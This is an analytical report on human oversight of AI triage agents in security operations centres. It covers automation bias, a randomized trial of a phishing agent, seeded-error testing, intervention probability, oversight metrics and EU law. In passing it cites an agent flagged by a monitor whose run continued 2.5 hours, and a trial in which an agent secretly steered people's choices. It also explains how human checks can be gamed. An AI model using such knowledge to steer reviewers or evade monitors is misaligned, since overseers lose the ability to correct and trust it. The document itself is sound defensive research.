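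Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations about language models. One manager described how people see the tool work, begin to trust it, and at some point "skip the review, because it's easier". They keep skipping it until the model is making decisions nobody meant to give it.

Over-reliance wouldn't matter if the model never made errors, as an engineer in the same study argued, but a model that makes fewer errors may let just as many attacks through if reviewers check it less carefully. Suppose an agent wrongly closes 20 attacks a year and the reviewer misses 20% of them, so four go undetected. If a new version wrongly closes only five, but the reviewer has relaxed and now misses 80%, four still go undetected.

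Volume also limits how carefully an analyst can check each verdict. An analyst who reviews 100 verdicts in an eight-hour shift can spend nearly five minutes on each, but at 400 verdicts that falls to 72 seconds.

Evidence is mixed on whether a high volume of alerts makes people check them less. Analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company went through 2,000 past alerts in about 45 minutes, which left too little time to read each one. But in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, the group with more false alarms took longer and caught about as many attacks. That experiment varied the share of false alarms rather than the length of the queue, so it doesn't show what people do when they are falling behind.

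An analyst who reads the agent's verdict first will tend to look for evidence that fits it. If the agent labels an email a harmless newsletter and cites its branding and unsubscribe link, the analyst may look for both, find them and agree. But a phishing email that copies a newsletter would have both too. Practitioners told Thurner and colleagues that language models can give coherent explanations for wrong answers, which makes this tendency harder to resist.

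Disagreeing with the agent usually takes more effort than agreeing. The analyst can agree by clicking a button, but disagreeing may require opening an incident, writing a justification and perhaps waking somebody up. An analyst who wrongly overrules the agent also bears the blame alone, while one who wrongly agrees can point to the tool. Several of the practitioners thought that analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with an AI.

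Analysts also rarely learn about their mistakes. If an analyst wrongly confirms that an alert is benign, the case closes, and the attack may not be discovered for months, if ever. Many organisations would be tempted to measure the agent's accuracy by how often analysts agree with it, but an agent would then score 100% if its reviewers simply approved everything.

A reviewer who checks only an agent's verdict on a single alert can also correctly agree with it and still miss an intrusion. In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an article on AI investigators for a Russian security site, Antipov (2026) points out that an agent may be right that one alert was false while related events still need investigation.

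In almost all the interviews by Thurner and colleagues, over-reliance got the highest risk rating, above invented facts and data leaks. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because the researchers had included over-reliance in their list of five risks to rate. A few practitioners also admitted that they didn't always verify a model's output. Their admissions are stronger evidence because people have a reason to hide this, but they don't show how many attacks the practitioners missed.

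### Microsoft's trial of a phishing agent

The best measurement comes from *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent tested in the trial. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious, most of which are harmless.

Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each a queue of 25 emails. For each email, they could look at material such as screenshots, links and cleaned attachments before deciding whether it was malicious. They couldn't go back and change an answer. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

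- The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The 56 in the "Aware" group saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation, with the emails it had called malicious at the front. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.
- The 59 in the "Blind" group got the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but without the verdicts or any mention of AI.

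The emails came from a random selection of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono planted errors. To create a missed attack, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to "not malicious" and attached an explanation that would suit a harmless one. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation for a real one. Each queue contained one planted missed attack and one planted false alarm. The other 23 emails, four of them attacks, had correct verdicts.

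| Agent's verdict | What the analyst decided | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Correct "not malicious" | Not malicious | 86% | 65% |
| Wrong "malicious" (planted) | Malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Wrong "not malicious" (planted) | Not malicious | 46% | 17% |

The analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict missed 46% of those attacks, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the agent. Each analyst had only one such email, so the percentages correspond to about 26 of 56 analysts and 9 of 52. There was clearly an effect, but its size is uncertain, with a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference of 12 to 46 percentage points.

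The agent's correct "not malicious" verdicts reduced false alarms. The control group called 35% of ordinary harmless emails malicious, while the Aware group called only 14% malicious. Seeing a "not malicious" verdict made analysts more willing to call any email harmless, including malicious ones.

For wrong "malicious" verdicts, the difference between 54% and 48% was not statistically significant, and the same rough calculation gives an interval from −13 to +24 points. Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts, and notes that the Aware group spent longer on malicious emails (2.8 minutes each, compared with 1.9; the paper labels these times as seconds, but only minutes match the total time per queue). The extra time suggests real investigation, but the interval is so wide that the trial can't rule out a fair amount of rubber-stamping here too.

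Analysts may be more likely to resist a verdict that creates work for them than one that saves them work. Consistent with this, analysts in the university field study by Banstola and colleagues often cancelled the action an agent recommended but never added one.

The trial doesn't show how much of the 29-point gap came from the verdict itself. In the Aware group, the planted missed attack was always among the last 20 emails, and the other 19 were harmless. A long run of harmless emails might make anyone less careful. The Blind group saw the same order without verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the two causes, but Bono doesn't report it.

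#### When it pays to agree

The Aware analysts were not necessarily careless. As Bono had told them, the agent was wrong on one in 20 of its "not malicious" verdicts. If an analyst judged 400 emails with that verdict without help, as accurately as the control group did, they would call about 150 malicious. Only about 17 of those would be attacks, so overruling the agent would be a mistake about eight times in nine.

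Analysts in the trial earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email, and their pay depended on their points and their speed. On those 150 emails, always agreeing with the agent would earn about 133 points, compared with about 66 for always overruling it. Agreeing was also faster, so accepting the agent's verdict paid best unless the evidence against it was unusually strong.

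Telling analysts to be more careful is therefore less likely to fix the problem. If a SOC wants analysts to overrule an agent that is right 95% of the time, it has to treat a missed attack as far more than four times worse than a false alarm and accept that most of the analysts' objections will be wrong.

### Whether to review what the agent closes

In the trial, analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute of their time as those without it. Bono attributes 83% of the improvement to analysts not reviewing emails that the agent judged benign, and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. The product closes the emails judged benign by default.

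The 6.5 figure applies when the agent makes no mistakes and 11.8% of emails are malicious, as in the original 93. It falls to 3.1 when the agent catches 80% of attacks, 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are correct, and 20% of emails are malicious. The figure also counts only the attacks that analysts find, with no penalty for those they never see, so an agent that sent them only the most obvious phishing emails could score very well.

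Bono recommends keeping the default, arguing that analysts tend to agree with the agent's "not malicious" verdicts, so their review adds little protection and takes a lot of time. But the analysts who saw the wrong verdicts still caught more than half of the planted attacks, and the control group caught most. The analysts' tendency to agree with the agent is at least as good a reason to hide the verdict as to end the review.

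Suppose 500 emails arrive, 100 of them malicious. The agent catches 80 attacks and wrongly flags 20 harmless emails. It judges the other 400 benign, including the remaining 20 attacks. The trial's miss rates and average times give a rough comparison of what can happen to those 400:

| | No review | Review with the verdict shown | Review without the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks lost, out of 20 | 20 | About 9 | About 3 |
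| Analyst time | None | 12 hours | 16 hours |
| Time per attack caught | Not applicable | 69 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Harmless emails called malicious | None | About 53 | About 133 |

Hiding the verdict takes less time per attack caught, because the analysts catch more, but it produces about 80 more false alarms. If each email the analysts call malicious takes another ten minutes to settle, the total rises to 23 hours with the verdict shown and 41 hours with it hidden. Catching the six or so extra attacks then takes about three hours each.

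Three hours is little to give up if an attack leads to a stolen password and a break-in, but a lot if the attack would have come to nothing. Many would, because at least one employee was suspicious enough to report the email. A SOC could reasonably decide either way, but it should know that leaving the default on is a choice between these risks.

Some attacks get through in every version. The agent caught 80 of every 100 attacks, but analysts who saw its correct "malicious" verdicts overruled 12% of them, so they would lose about ten more. If nobody reviews the agent's other verdicts, the agent and analysts together catch about 70 attacks in 100. The control group caught 79% without an agent. After adjusting for the analysts' experience, Bono estimates the gap at four points, which is not statistically significant. But a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss of several points,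 so it doesn't show that the agent improves productivity without reducing protection.

#### Planted errors and common attacks

The trial probably makes review look better than it would be in practice, because the agent had recognised every attack whose verdict Bono changed. The attacks it really misses are likely to be the ones that look most like ordinary mail, and these would fool people more often too. The control group's 17% miss rate is therefore probably too low for the agent's real errors, and reviewers who weren't shown the verdict would probably miss more than three of the 20.

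Attacks were also unusually common in the trial. If only 1% of emails were malicious, the 20 missed attacks would be hidden among about 9,900 closed emails instead of 400. At the speeds in the trial, analysts would need at least 24 hours of work to catch each attack, whether or not they saw the verdicts. Without the verdicts, they would also raise nearly 3,500 false alarms. Even these estimates are optimistic, because analysts would probably get worse at spotting attacks as attacks became rarer.

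At a 1% attack rate, Bono is right that people shouldn't review everything the agent closes. At 20%, the trial's results support reviewing at least some of it. At the 11.8% rate in Microsoft's sample, reviewers would spend about two hours for each attack they caught, not counting follow-up. An organisation has to know its own attack rate before it applies the trial's conclusion, and it can't learn that rate from the agent's verdicts alone because they leave out the attacks the agent misses.

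### What else is known about bias in SOCs

Research on automation bias in SOCs consists mostly of recommendations. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) screened 599 articles and analysed 48 for their review, *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*. They describe analysts who rely too much on automation and fail to seek information that would confirm or contradict its output. Under their guidelines, a tool should show the reasons for each recommendation, its confidence in that recommendation, its reliability over time, and the options it rejected.

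The Microsoft trial is a partial test of this advice. The Aware group had an explanation for each verdict and an accurate statement of the agent's reliability, and still missed 46% of the planted attacks. Disclosure may have contributed to those misses, since an accurate figure of 95% is a good reason to agree with the agent. Analysts still need to know when a tool is unreliable, and the trial didn't test confidence levels for each email or a list of rejected options. But disclosure alone shouldn't count as a safeguard.

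Their companion review, *Humans and Automation*, recommends more automation for well-defined processes and less severe threats, with analysts in charge of ambiguous ones. This seems sensible, but it depends on sorting the cases correctly. If the agent mistakes an attack for a routine newsletter, the case will be treated as well-defined and may never reach an analyst.

Analysts may not want to check a machine's work. In *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2025) surveyed 720 analysts about who should handle tasks at two stages of incident response. They favoured either entirely human or fully automated work and had little desire for anything in between. Reviewing an agent's verdicts falls in between, so a SOC that relies on it needs analysts to pay sustained attention to work that many of them would rather not do.

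#### Evidence that analysts keep the decision

Some analysts do make decisions themselves. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months from May 2023. The analysts worked for eSentire, a company that monitors other organisations' networks around the clock.

Only about 4% of the queries asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. The largest group, 31%, concerned commands that analysts had found on a machine, typically asking something like "what does this do". Only 3% of these asked for a verdict, and they came from seven analysts. Another 22% of all queries asked for help with writing. Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts want evidence and context so that they can decide for themselves.

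This is good evidence about what these analysts chose to ask, but the tool was a chat window with no access to the SOC's own systems, so an analyst had to be investigating already, notice something unclear and paste it in. The phishing agent gives its verdict before the analyst has looked at anything, and people who never ask a machine for a decision may still accept one in that situation.

An explanation can also contain a judgement that nobody asked for. When analysts asked what a command did, GPT-4 often inferred its purpose and pointed out suspicious behaviour. An analyst could adopt GPT-4's verdict from that answer, and the researchers would still have counted the query as a request for understanding. They didn't measure whether the answers were right or whether the analysts' decisions improved.

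The analysts were volunteers from one company, and a single person sent roughly 600 of the queries. Ndichu and colleagues classify the study as not yet replicated. The model is also old, and analysts may hand over more of the decision to a better one. CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the research, describes plans in *AI cybersecurity study* for a follow-up with two years of data and accounts of the analysts' experiences. The follow-up could show whether the share of queries asking for a verdict grows as people get used to the tool.

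The two studies are compatible, because analysts can prefer to make their own decisions and still decide differently after reading a verdict. The practical difference for a SOC is whether the tool answers an analyst's question or gives the analyst a verdict to confirm.

### Ways to keep the check independent

Hiding the agent's verdict is the remedy with the most direct support, although that support comes from one comparison in one trial. But if analysts see verdicts on flagged emails and none on the rest, they will soon work out that no verdict means "benign". A SOC can avoid this by mixing some flagged emails, also without verdicts, into the queue of closed emails. The order also has to be random, or it will reveal the agent's verdicts.

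The agent's verdicts helped analysts recognise harmless emails, so hiding all of them would lose much of the agent's value. It is better to show the agent's reasoning on cases it escalates, where the analyst needs to start quickly, and to hide it when the review is meant to catch the agent's mistakes.

#### Samples of closed cases

Most SOCs close far too many cases to review all of them this way, but they can review a random sample. If the sample shows the agent's verdicts, it will make the agent look better than it is. With the trial's miss rates, an agent that is wrong on 5% of its closures would appear to be wrong on about 2.7% if reviewers saw the verdicts, and on about 4.2% if they didn't. (Both figures assume that someone weeds out the reviewers' false alarms.)

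A random sample is better at revealing a bad agent than at catching attacks. If reviewers check 300 closed alerts and find no attack, the organisation can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its closures are wrong, assuming they miss nothing. For a SOC that closes 10,000 alerts a day, 1% would be 100 missed attacks. To lower that 1% to one in 10,000, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 alerts without finding an attack.

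The SOC can therefore spend part of its reviewing time on alerts where mistakes are more likely or would do more harm, such as those the agent closed after an empty search or those from machines that hold backups. It should keep some of the sample random, because a targeted sample covers only the alerts where someone already expects trouble. Some SOCs may also want to add known errors to the queue to test the reviewers on an ongoing basis.

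#### An independent judgement first

The analyst can also record a verdict before seeing the agent's. This keeps the analyst's judgement independent and gives them regular practice, and they can still read the agent's reasoning when the two verdicts disagree. A SOC would probably not want this for an attack in progress, when reading the agent's summary first could save several minutes.

Singh and colleagues note that delaying an AI's output can reduce over-reliance but may lead people to rely on it too little. The control group in the Microsoft trial called 35% of harmless emails malicious, so people who stick to their first judgement would cause many false alarms. If they defer to the agent whenever it disagrees, the delay achieves nothing. It seems best to have disagreements settled by a second analyst who isn't told which verdict was the agent's.

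That takes a lot of analyst time. In the example with 400 closed emails, the first analyst would disagree with the agent about 150 times, and about 17 of those emails would be attacks. The method best suits a small sample of closures and high-impact actions, such as taking a production server offline, where a SOC may make only a few decisions a day.

#### Explanations and warnings

Many of the practitioners that Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted model output to include reasons and sources so that they could check it. Others doubted that this would help, because a model can produce a persuasive argument for a wrong answer. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) cites a study by Nyre-Yu and colleagues in which a SOC tool that explained its output got little use and did not improve analysts' accuracy. Links to the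 original records are more useful than explanations for checking output, as they are in a request to intervene.

Warning analysts that AI can be biased may not help much either. In an experiment reported in *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026), people were more likely to see a recommendation as biased when they disagreed with it, whether it came from a person or an AI. If experienced analysts behave the same way, which the experiment didn't test, a warning will make them suspicious only of verdicts they already doubt.

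Changing the software may work better than warning its users. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared Airbus and Boeing and found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. A review screen makes agreeing easier than disagreeing if "agree" is already selected or if only disagreement requires a written reason. A SOC can ask for one line of evidence whether the analyst agrees or disagrees, and add a "not sure" button that passes the case to a colleague.

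Managers also have to leave enough time for the review and accept objections that turn out to be wrong. At the accuracy in the Microsoft trial, an analyst who overruled the agent nine times would be wrong about eight times and catch one attack. If managers count the mistakes in the analyst's performance review but not the caught attack, the analyst will learn to agree with the agent.

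## Testing whether a person could still intervene

To find out whether an analyst could still step in, an organisation has to test the analyst, partly on cases where it already knows the agent is wrong.

### Intervention probability

Kang and colleagues define an intervention probability that an auditor can check:

P_int(s, t) = Pr(qualified override within τ_O | s, t)

Here s is the agent's control state, such as advising or acting alone, t is the time, and τ_O is the longest an override may take. The result is the chance that a qualified person overrides the agent within that time. Kang and colleagues would estimate it from acknowledgement logs, the availability of the override channel and confirmations from on-call staff, but they give no worked example.

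The chance that an analyst could still intervene can be estimated simply by multiplying the probabilities of each step. Each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, so the probability of understanding a case is calculated only from analysts who answered in time.

| Step | Example | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The channel works | 0.99 | Test pages, and drills in which someone halts the agent |
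| Someone answers in time | 0.90 | Acknowledgement logs, counting unanswered requests as failures |
| That person understands the case | 0.80 | Drills in which the organiser knows the answer |
| That person has authority and access | 0.95 | Trial logins and harmless test actions at the start of each shift |

0.99 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68

Each step usually succeeds, but in about one case in three nobody could stop the agent in time. The chain also helps in deciding what to fix. A perfect channel would barely change the chance of stopping the agent in time, whereas raising understanding from 0.8 to 0.9 would increase that chance to 0.76.

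An average can hide the hours when analysts are less likely to answer in time. Suppose two-thirds of requests arrive by day, when analysts answer 98% in time, and the rest at night, when they answer 74%. The average is still 90%, but the intervention probability is 0.74 by day and 0.56 at night. This probability also depends on the control state. If an agent completes a drastic action in two seconds, no analyst can answer quickly enough to override it, so the probability is zero unless someone has to approve the action first or can undo it before it does harm.

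The individual figures can also be weaker evidence than they seem. An analyst who confirms that they are on call may still have an expired password. A year of weekly channel tests without a failure only rules out failure rates above about 5.6%, at 95% confidence. Hourly automatic tests without a failure could rule out rates above 1% in under two weeks, but they don't show whether the message that arrives would wake anyone. None of these tests covers an intruder who disables the channel on purpose.

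So far the chain gives the chance that a person *could* intervene. To override the agent, the person must also disagree with it. In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict still caught 54% of the planted attacks. If a SOC's analysts overruled wrong proposals at that rate, the 0.68 chance that a person could intervene would become a 0.37 chance of an override. This estimate is rough, because a drill that tests understanding may already count some of the same failures. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report on how AI companies oversee their own agents, cites a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their agent had secretly been assigned to favour.

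### Why the usual figures mislead

Most SOCs could produce several measures of oversight from their existing logs, but each can look good for a bad reason:

| Measure | A reassuring result | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Override latency, 95th percentile | 20 minutes | The log leaves out requests that nobody answered |
| Override rate | 0.5% of proposals | The reviewer approves nearly everything |
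| Time per decision | Four minutes | The analyst opened the case and went to get coffee |
| Share of requests unanswered | 1% | Analysts press "accept" to silence the pager |
| Misses found in closed cases | None this quarter | Nobody looked very hard |

Kang and colleagues pass a team on latency if the 95th percentile of its override times is within the limit τ_O. Suppose analysts answer 90 of 100 requests, all within 20 minutes, and never answer the other ten. With a 20-minute limit, the team passes if the log records only completed overrides, but fails if the ten unanswered requests are counted as infinitely late.

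The test should also measure the time until the agent has stopped. In one incident at OpenAI that Pistillo and colleagues describe, a monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not end until 2.5 hours after that. A SOC that measured only the time to acknowledgement would have recorded three minutes and left out the 2.5 hours that followed.

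Latency measured in quiet months is also a poor guide to how quickly people would respond during a surge. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at Anthropic review about 50 records of agent activity a week. At that pace, reviewing 5,000 flags from a single incident would take nearly two years. Reviewers would presumably work faster in an emergency, though perhaps not fast enough.

The override rate is the easiest of these figures to misread. Suppose a reviewer sees 1,000 proposals and overrides five. The reviewer may have caught all five of the agent's errors, or only five of 40. Ghanem recommends comparing the override rate with the agent's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it. This comparison exposes reviewers who override far too rarely, but matching rates don't show that a reviewer is catching errors, since all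 five overrides could have been of correct proposals.

Time per decision is most useful at the extremes. An analyst who approves a case in five seconds can't have read three pages of logs. But if managers set a minimum time, analysts can meet it by leaving the window open. Misses found in closed cases are better evidence because each is a real failure, but the number found depends on how many cases someone rechecks and how carefully. Managers need cases with known answers to tell a good agent from an inattentive analyst.

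### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that an organisation places among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Airports have done this for years. *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* (2020) describes software that projects fictional weapons and bombs onto X-ray images of passengers' bags. Pistillo and colleagues note that American clinical laboratories must also process samples whose results the regulator knows but they don't. AI companies have let outsiders test their automated monitors with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

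#### Building the cases

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend planting errors of a specified kind in cases that someone has otherwise verified. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, adds that the tester should keep a verified reference and introduce one known change. A SOC could combine them as follows:

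1. Choose an error that reviewers have to catch, such as the agent closing an alert about a stolen account.
2. Take a past case that investigators have already settled, and keep an untouched copy.
3. Change one thing, such as the agent's verdict or the result of one search.
4. Ask an analyst who doesn't know the answer to solve the case with plenty of time. If the evidence isn't sufficient, discard it.
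5. Write down the correct decision and its deadline, then mix the case into the queue.

Some of the changes should remove evidence. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. In all seven that no system caught, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human analysts may differ from AI systems, but a SOC should still test whether they notice a missing login record.

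The queue also needs past cases in which the agent was right. Otherwise, as Gan and Gan point out, a reviewer who rejects everything gets a perfect score. They combine catches and false alarms in a standard measure of how well someone tells errors from correct work:

d′ = z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct cases rejected)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A reviewer who catches 70% of errors and rejects 5% of correct cases scores about 2.2. A second reviewer who catches 90% of errors but rejects 40% of correct cases scores about 1.5, so the extra catches come from rejecting more cases, not from better judgement.

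#### Planted errors that are too easy

As in Microsoft's trial, planted errors may be easier to catch than the agent's own. Ghanem gives a way to measure this. Let b be the chance that the agent gets a case wrong and t the chance that the reviewer misses the error. Both vary from case to case, and the share of all cases in which an error gets past both is

P_escape = average(b) × average(t) + covariance(b, t)

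The covariance is positive when the same cases are hard for both the agent and the reviewer. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. The agent is wrong on 1% of easy cases and 9% of hard ones, and the reviewer misses 10% of the agent's errors in easy cases and 50% in hard ones. The averages are 5% and 30%, so if the failures were independent, errors would get past the reviewer in 1.5% of cases. The actual rate is 2.3%, because most of the agent's errors are in the hard cases, where the reviewer misses more of them.

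If the SOC spread its planted errors evenly over easy and hard cases, it would conclude that reviewers miss 30% of errors, when they miss 46% of the agent's. Ghanem calls the ratio of the second figure to the first ρ, which here is about 1.5. The best errors to plant are therefore ones the agent has made, taken from audits of closed cases. A new version of the agent may make different errors, so the SOC has to collect new ones after each update.

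#### Keeping the test safe and secret

A seeded case must never cause real containment. If an analyst responds to one by isolating a server, the software should intercept the command, record the decision and tell the analyst it was a test. It should withdraw all seeded cases as soon as a real incident begins, and keep them out of the data the agent learns from. The organiser must be reachable at any hour, in case an analyst is about to wake a manager or call an outside response company over an invented attack.

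Two people outside the shift should hold the list of seeds. Ghanem warns that an adversary who learns a test set can optimise against it, and recommends rotating the cases. An intruder might also make a real attack look like one of the tests, so analysts should treat every case as real, even when they suspect a test.

Analysts will learn to recognise seeds by anything that sets them apart, such as old dates or a machine that no longer exists. A large library makes this harder, but *A Reference Architecture for Plausible Threat Image Projection (TIP)* cites a minimum of 1,000 images and 250 threat objects for airports, far more than most SOCs could build. A SOC can at least retire each seed after use. It can also ask an analyst from another team to pick out the seeds, and revise them if that analyst does better than chance.

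Even a well-hidden test changes the work it measures. If real errors occur once every ten weeks and the SOC plants one a week, errors become 11 times as common, and reviewers probably pay more attention. This effect is partly intended. According to *Automated X-ray Image Analysis for Cargo Security* (2016), projected threats can improve detection by showing operators more examples of threats they rarely see, and software can choose the kinds an operator tends to miss. But a SOC should leave cases chosen this way out of the score, or the analysts who get the hardest practice will look the worst. The score also applies only while the SOC keeps planting errors. Pistillo and colleagues think these tests plausibly overstate detection in real work, since people behave differently when they suspect a test.

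### How much twenty cases can show

If analysts catch 14 of 20 seeded errors, the catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85%. The team could plausibly be missing as many as half of all errors or as few as one in seven.

| Errors caught | 95% interval for the true catch rate |
|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 48% to 85% |
| 70 of 100 | 60% to 78% |
| 280 of 400 | 65% to 74% |

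If the SOC requires a catch rate of 80%, a score of 14 out of 20 doesn't show whether the team meets it. Only a perfect 20 would put the whole confidence interval above 80%, since even 19 leaves a lower limit of 76%. Twenty cases are therefore enough to identify a very poor reviewer but usually too few to confirm a good one. At one seeded case a day, a team would need more than three months to reach 100. Pooling analysts' results reaches 100 cases sooner than testing each analyst separately, but it can hide someone who catches almost nothing.

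Clean cases matter as much as seeded ones. In an example with a 5% false-alarm rate, Gan and Gan estimate that 100 seeded and 100 clean cases give d′ a standard error of about 0.25. Using 400 clean cases instead reduces the error to 0.16, because most of the uncertainty comes from the rare false alarms.

The SOC should also repeat the test without the agent's help. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, an organisation with a modest automated checker caught 86.8% of errors while the checker worked and 75.0% when it first failed. With a much better checker, the organisation caught 99.3%, but it then let its staff's practice lapse and caught only 21.5% when the checker failed. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and don't predict what a real SOC would lose, but they show how scores with the agent can improve while the ability to work without it collapses.

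### What to do after a failed test

Suppose an organisation requires an intervention probability of 0.9 and measures 0.68. It has three options, and should try them in this order:

1. Restore the conditions for intervention.
2. Narrow what the agent may do.
3. Stop claiming human oversight, and require the system to be safe without it.

The drill records show which conditions to restore. A second person on call might raise the share of requests answered in time to 0.99, and trial logins might raise access to 0.99 as well. Clearer requests and more practice might raise understanding to 0.9. Together these changes would bring the probability to 0.87, which is much better but still a failure.

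Skill takes the longest to restore, and a team can fall below the required level while it waits for retraining to work. Gan and Gan illustrate this with a team that loses 10% of its capability each period and has to wait four periods for new training to help. If the team starts exactly at the required level, it falls to 73% of that level before the training takes effect. To stay above the requirement throughout, it would have to start 37% above it. According to Gan and Gan, American nuclear regulators require recent practice as well as a licence, so a reactor operator who works too few shifts in a quarter has to complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming.

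While the repairs are under way, the agent should have less authority. It might keep the power to set limits on file changes that expire automatically, but lose the power to freeze accounts at night. If analysts are approving wrong proposals, the SOC could require approval for fewer actions and give analysts more time for each. It could also lengthen τ_O with a holding action, provided a drill shows that the action slows an attack.

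Some organisations will still fail this test, perhaps because they can't afford a night shift. Ghanem argues that an operator without the competence, information or time to review an action "is not oversight and should not be counted as such". The organisation should then record that nobody oversees the agent at night and allow only actions whose mistakes it could tolerate until morning. If an unanswered attack would still do unacceptable damage, removing the claim of oversight corrects the record but doesn't prevent the damage, so the organisation has to buy outside cover or stop relying on the agent at night.

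### Due care after an incident

When an agent does cause harm, the same test records help to establish who could have prevented it. Kang and colleagues propose seven conditions that show whether an organisation took due care:

| Condition | What the organisation has to show |
|---|---|
| Declared scope | A dated version of the agent's written scope and a list of forbidden actions |
| Human involvement | Advance authorisation of high-impact actions and review within τ_O |
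| Independent evaluation | Simulated attacks and trial runs within the scope |
| Tamper-evident logs | Inputs, software versions, commands and overrides, in a record the agent can't rewrite |
| Updates | Safety-critical updates installed by the vendor's deadline |
| Working override | Several override channels, with regular rehearsals of override and rollback |
| Incident reports | Reports to a registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days |

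An organisation has to meet all seven conditions. Kang and colleagues call the set a "Mitigation Safe Harbor" but don't propose it as legal immunity. None of the conditions explicitly requires reviewers to catch seeded errors, so a SOC with excellent logs and rehearsals held on schedule could pass while its analysts approve everything. A minimum catch rate for seeded errors would be a sensible eighth condition.

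The conditions feed into a formula for how much of the accountability falls on the organisation that deployed the agent:

L = α × [action outside scope] + β × (1 − P_int) + γ × [due-care condition violated]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't, and policymakers set the weights α, β and γ. With all three weights at 1 and an intervention probability of 0.68, an action inside the scope scores 0.32 if the organisation met every condition. The same action outside the scope scores 1.32, and a violated condition raises that to 2.32. Kang and colleagues intend L to structure an investigation, not to calculate damages. Investigators would separately examine each party's role, authority, duties and evidence. They might find a vendor responsible for an unsafe update, for instance, or a cloud provider responsible for logs that never arrived.

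The formula has some weaknesses. A missing override channel can count twice, because it both lowers P_int and violates a condition. An organisation can also avoid the α term by defining a scope so broadly that nothing falls outside it, although the independent evaluation might expose this. The formula's best feature is the β term, which makes the organisation more accountable the less chance it gave anyone to intervene.

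### Blame and the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that, in practice, people tend to blame the nearest human operator when an automated system fails, even if that operator had little control over it. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. An analyst who has 72 seconds to approve each verdict, and whose name is on the record, could easily be blamed in this way.

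Ghanem discusses a seemingly opposite problem, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the responsibility gap. As a system's behaviour comes to depend more on its training than on its designer's choices, it becomes harder to hold anyone fairly responsible. The two problems can occur together, because an organisation that can't say who is responsible may blame whoever clicked "approve". Ghanem proposes that the organisation name an accountable owner in advance, separate from the analysts, who sets the agent's limits and answers for the results.

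An analyst who had 20 minutes, good evidence and a record of catching similar errors, but approved a disastrous action without opening the case, still deserves some of the blame. Drill and seeded-error records help investigators distinguish that analyst from one who had no realistic chance to intervene. These records will help only if analysts trust the tests, so a SOC should use individual scores mainly for training, and for discipline only as a last resort.

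### Whether the EU's AI Act requires any of this

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, intervene in or halt their operation, and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. As Gan and Gan point out, the Act doesn't specify how those people keep their competence once AI does the routine work.

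Most security tools probably fall outside both articles, which cover only high-risk systems. The closest high-risk category is AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the European Commission's draft guidelines exclude tools used solely for cybersecurity from this category. The draft lists AI that monitors the cybersecurity of energy grid networks as an example of a system that isn't high-risk.

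The answer is less certain for an agent that can shut down physical equipment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft dates from May, before an amending law changed the definition of a safety component in July, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026. The amended definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes AI systems whose malfunction would endanger health and safety. A water company's security agent that could disconnect the controls of its pumps might fit that description, even though its purpose is cybersecurity.

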